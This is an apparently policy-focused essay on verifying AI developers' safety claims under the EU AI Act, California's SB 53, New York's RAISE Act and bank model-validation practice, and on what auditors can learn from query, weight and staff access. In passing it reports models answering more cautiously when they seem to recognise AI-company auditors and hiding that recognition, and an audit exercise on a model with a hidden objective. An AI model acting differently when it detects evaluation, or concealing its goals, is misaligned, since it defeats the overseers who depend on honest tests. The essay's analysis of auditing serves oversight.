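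The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation on these models and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A false or misleading answer to a formal request can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be €15 million, many times New York's limit for a first violation. Developers are still responsible for routine checks, and the Commission evaluates a model only if it decides to.

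The Act relies more on the supplier's own statements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier writes technical documentation and, for most of the listed uses, assesses its own product. It then declares that the product conforms and enters it in the public database. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a declaration, not a certification. The Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first now apply from December 2027.

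China has companies test their AI services' answers before a public launch. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 technical standard for these services called for sampling at least 1,000 questions from the company's own test bank, with acceptable answers to at least 90%. Many of the questions concern content that the state forbids. A successful filing is therefore evidence that a service mostly met the state's content rules on the questions sampled, but up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 could have been unacceptable.

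### How bank supervisors separate the list from the check

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, has separate principles for the inventory and validation of models. One covers identifying models, classifying their risk and listing them in an inventory. Another requires validation by people independent of the model's development.

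A supervisor can learn from the bank's inventory that a loan-default model exists and who owns it. Validators examine the model's data and assumptions and compare its forecasts with actual defaults. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default and 5% did, the validators can demand a correction or limit the model's use. A supervisor can then examine the inventory, the validators' work and how managers responded.

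A company could manage Larch in the same way. Its registry would name the owner and version, and a separate team would test the model and be able to block its release. Success would be harder to measure than in banking, because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while nobody automatically learns that a customer followed bad advice from Larch. The team would have to decide what counts as an error and look for examples. Its members would also be company employees, so a buyer could not treat their report as a third party's.

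### Checking published safety reports

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law trusts developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then meant to verify the developers' claims.

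Verification is less developed. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. They also describe the state as still deciding how much detail frameworks must include and how officials should sort incident reports. They value SB 53 as a source of evidence for later policy, a more modest purpose than certifying today's models.

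Outsiders have done some checking by comparing companies' documents over time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave no company a grade above C+ in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The grades depend on the institute's own criteria. Comparing old and new documents can show whether a commitment has changed, but not whether the company honoured it.

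A company that weakens a commitment may still be acting lawfully. Under the RAISE Act, the Attorney General could penalise a large developer for breaching its framework, but the developer can loosen the framework first. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which at least gives critics something specific to object to.

New York cannot have an enforcement record until the Act takes effect. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review. In California, Wiener said in February, when SB 53 had applied for about a month, that it was too soon to judge the law.

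### What auditors can establish with different kinds of access

An auditor who can only query a model can look for faults and repeat a published test on the live service. But the auditor sees only the answers, and the model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is auditing it. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but people who seemed to work at AI companies tended to get more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that this recognition is "no longer visible" in newer models.

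Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when the model does not appear to detect them. Steinhardt doubts that reading random conversations is enough, because it does not let auditors anticipate problems. Auditors could combine sampling with constructed tests, which can look for problems that customers have not yet triggered.

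An auditor with access to the weights can run stronger tests, such as computing the digest, running the model without its filters, reading its activations, and training it further to see whether hidden abilities appear. In Marks and colleagues' exercise, only the team limited to queries failed to find the model's hidden objective. But even with complete access to the weights, an auditor could not tell from them that the developer had tried 27 versions or dropped an unfavourable test from the system card.

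To check a company's disclosures, auditors need access to its records and staff. Internal evaluations and incident reports can show which results the company left out, and employees can explain which documents matter. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 could have told an auditor two months before the breach at Hugging Face. An auditor who could only query the finished model would probably have learned nothing about what the team saw.

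| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A particular fault exists; a published score is repeatable on the live service | Whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test |
| Weights and internals | Which file was tested; whether more training reveals hidden abilities | Which versions and results the developer left out |
| Staff and records | What the developer tested, what it knew and who approved the release | Whether the developer's tests missed a fault |

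These kinds of access work best together. Reading incident reports helps people choose which behaviour to test, and testing the model helps them decide what to ask the staff. None of them removes the statistical limits on what a test can show about requests that weren't tested.

### Auditing the promise and auditing the model

Suppose the vendor's safety framework requires every version of Larch to take the 500-request medical-advice test, and lets a manager release a version only if it refuses at least 95% of the requests. A compliance auditor would check the test log for version 8, recount the refusals and confirm that the right manager approved the release. If Larch refused 490 requests, or 98%, the vendor would pass the audit.

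An auditor of behaviour would write new requests and give them to the model. They might find that version 8 of Larch readily recommends doses to characters in a story, even though the vendor followed its framework exactly. Conversely, if the vendor skipped the test before release, it would fail the compliance audit even if the model never recommended doses.

A compliance audit is still useful because it can catch a company that invents results, ignores its own threshold or releases a model before the test has finished. Outsiders can rarely discover these failures. The audit is also easier to standardise, because the framework sets out what the auditor should look for. But its value depends on the framework. If the vendor had promised only to "consider appropriate medical testing", almost any conduct would pass.

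A public audit report should therefore state which kind of audit took place. The statement "An independent auditor found that the company followed its framework" is about the company, but readers may take it as a claim about the model, especially if the company prints it next to a safety score.

### Independence, payment and speed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could question staff and read records, which is more access than any of the three American state laws guarantees a government tester.

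Evaluators who work alongside staff might also lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks would come to see the staff almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who keep their distance avoid this problem, but employees may tell them less. Rotating the evaluators, or having a regulator choose them, would reduce the risk while preserving access.

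The right to publish is also limited, because Anthropic could still remove information that is sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary. Amodei wrote that the company could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. But a serious security flaw is both unfavourable and sensitive, and the company would decide whether to treat it as sensitive. Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question.

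New York's RAISE Act partly addresses redactions in developers' own documents. A developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Evaluators could ask for the same terms, with someone outside the company deciding disputes.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Like the pledges on embedded evaluators, it could give auditors access that the law does not, but a company could withdraw that access if the findings were inconvenient.

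An auditor that a developer chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, because it may worry about losing the next contract. McKernon and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies, whose ratings contributed to the subprime crisis of 2008, and to Boeing, where investigators blamed shortcomings in the company's certification arrangements with the American aviation regulator. They recommend that governments run model registries themselves, with little outsourcing. New York charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, but they cannot switch to a more lenient office.

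A government would still have to find qualified staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Few people have this expertise, and they move between companies, research groups and government. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives developers' incident reports. These moves bring knowledge where it is needed, but an auditor may be assessing a future employer.

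Companies can release new models more often than annual audits take place. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who tested the first model and reported a year later would be describing a product that many customers had stopped using. A compliance audit stays useful longer because it can check whether the company followed the same procedure for every release that year. Evidence about behaviour needs to be updated with each new model or after any large change to its configuration.

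### Liability or paperwork

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that documents make promises enforceable. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and says it holds developers to their safety commitments. Without such a law, a company can quietly skip a test it promised to run, whereas New York's law allows a penalty for skipping the test and another for making a false statement about it.

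The threat of a fine depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company expects a one-in-ten chance of discovery if it hides a bad result. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $100,000. A company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $42 million a month, so even a short product delay could cost it more. A scandal or a customer's lawsuit could add much larger losses, and later violations carry higher fines. But the statutory penalty alone is a weak deterrent, and raising the chance of discovery through audits or whistleblowers would strengthen it as effectively as raising the fine.

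Critics can also argue that liability for broken promises discourages developers from making precise ones. A developer that promises only "rigorous evaluation" takes less risk than one that names a test and a pass mark, which the Attorney General could check. Regulators could limit this by specifying how detailed a framework must be, one of the implementation choices that Singer and colleagues examine.

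The laws are strongest on claims about the past. Internal records can show whether a company ran a test, what score it recorded and who approved the release, and an executive who knows this has a reason to report those facts truthfully. The laws are much weaker on predictions, because the good-faith exception may protect a developer that reasonably and sincerely states that its model poses little catastrophic risk, even if the model then causes a disaster. Since the law penalises lies, a buyer can treat such a statement as somewhat more likely to be honest, but the penalties do not improve the developer's ability to forecast.

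New York could improve the evidence without new legislation. Under the section that created the register, a disclosure statement must contain all the information DIGIT requires, which appears to allow more than names and addresses. DIGIT could ask for a digest of each deployed model's weights and the configuration the developer used for its safety tests. If the Binghamton centre later got access to a model, its staff could check that they had the same file and repeat the tests with the same settings.
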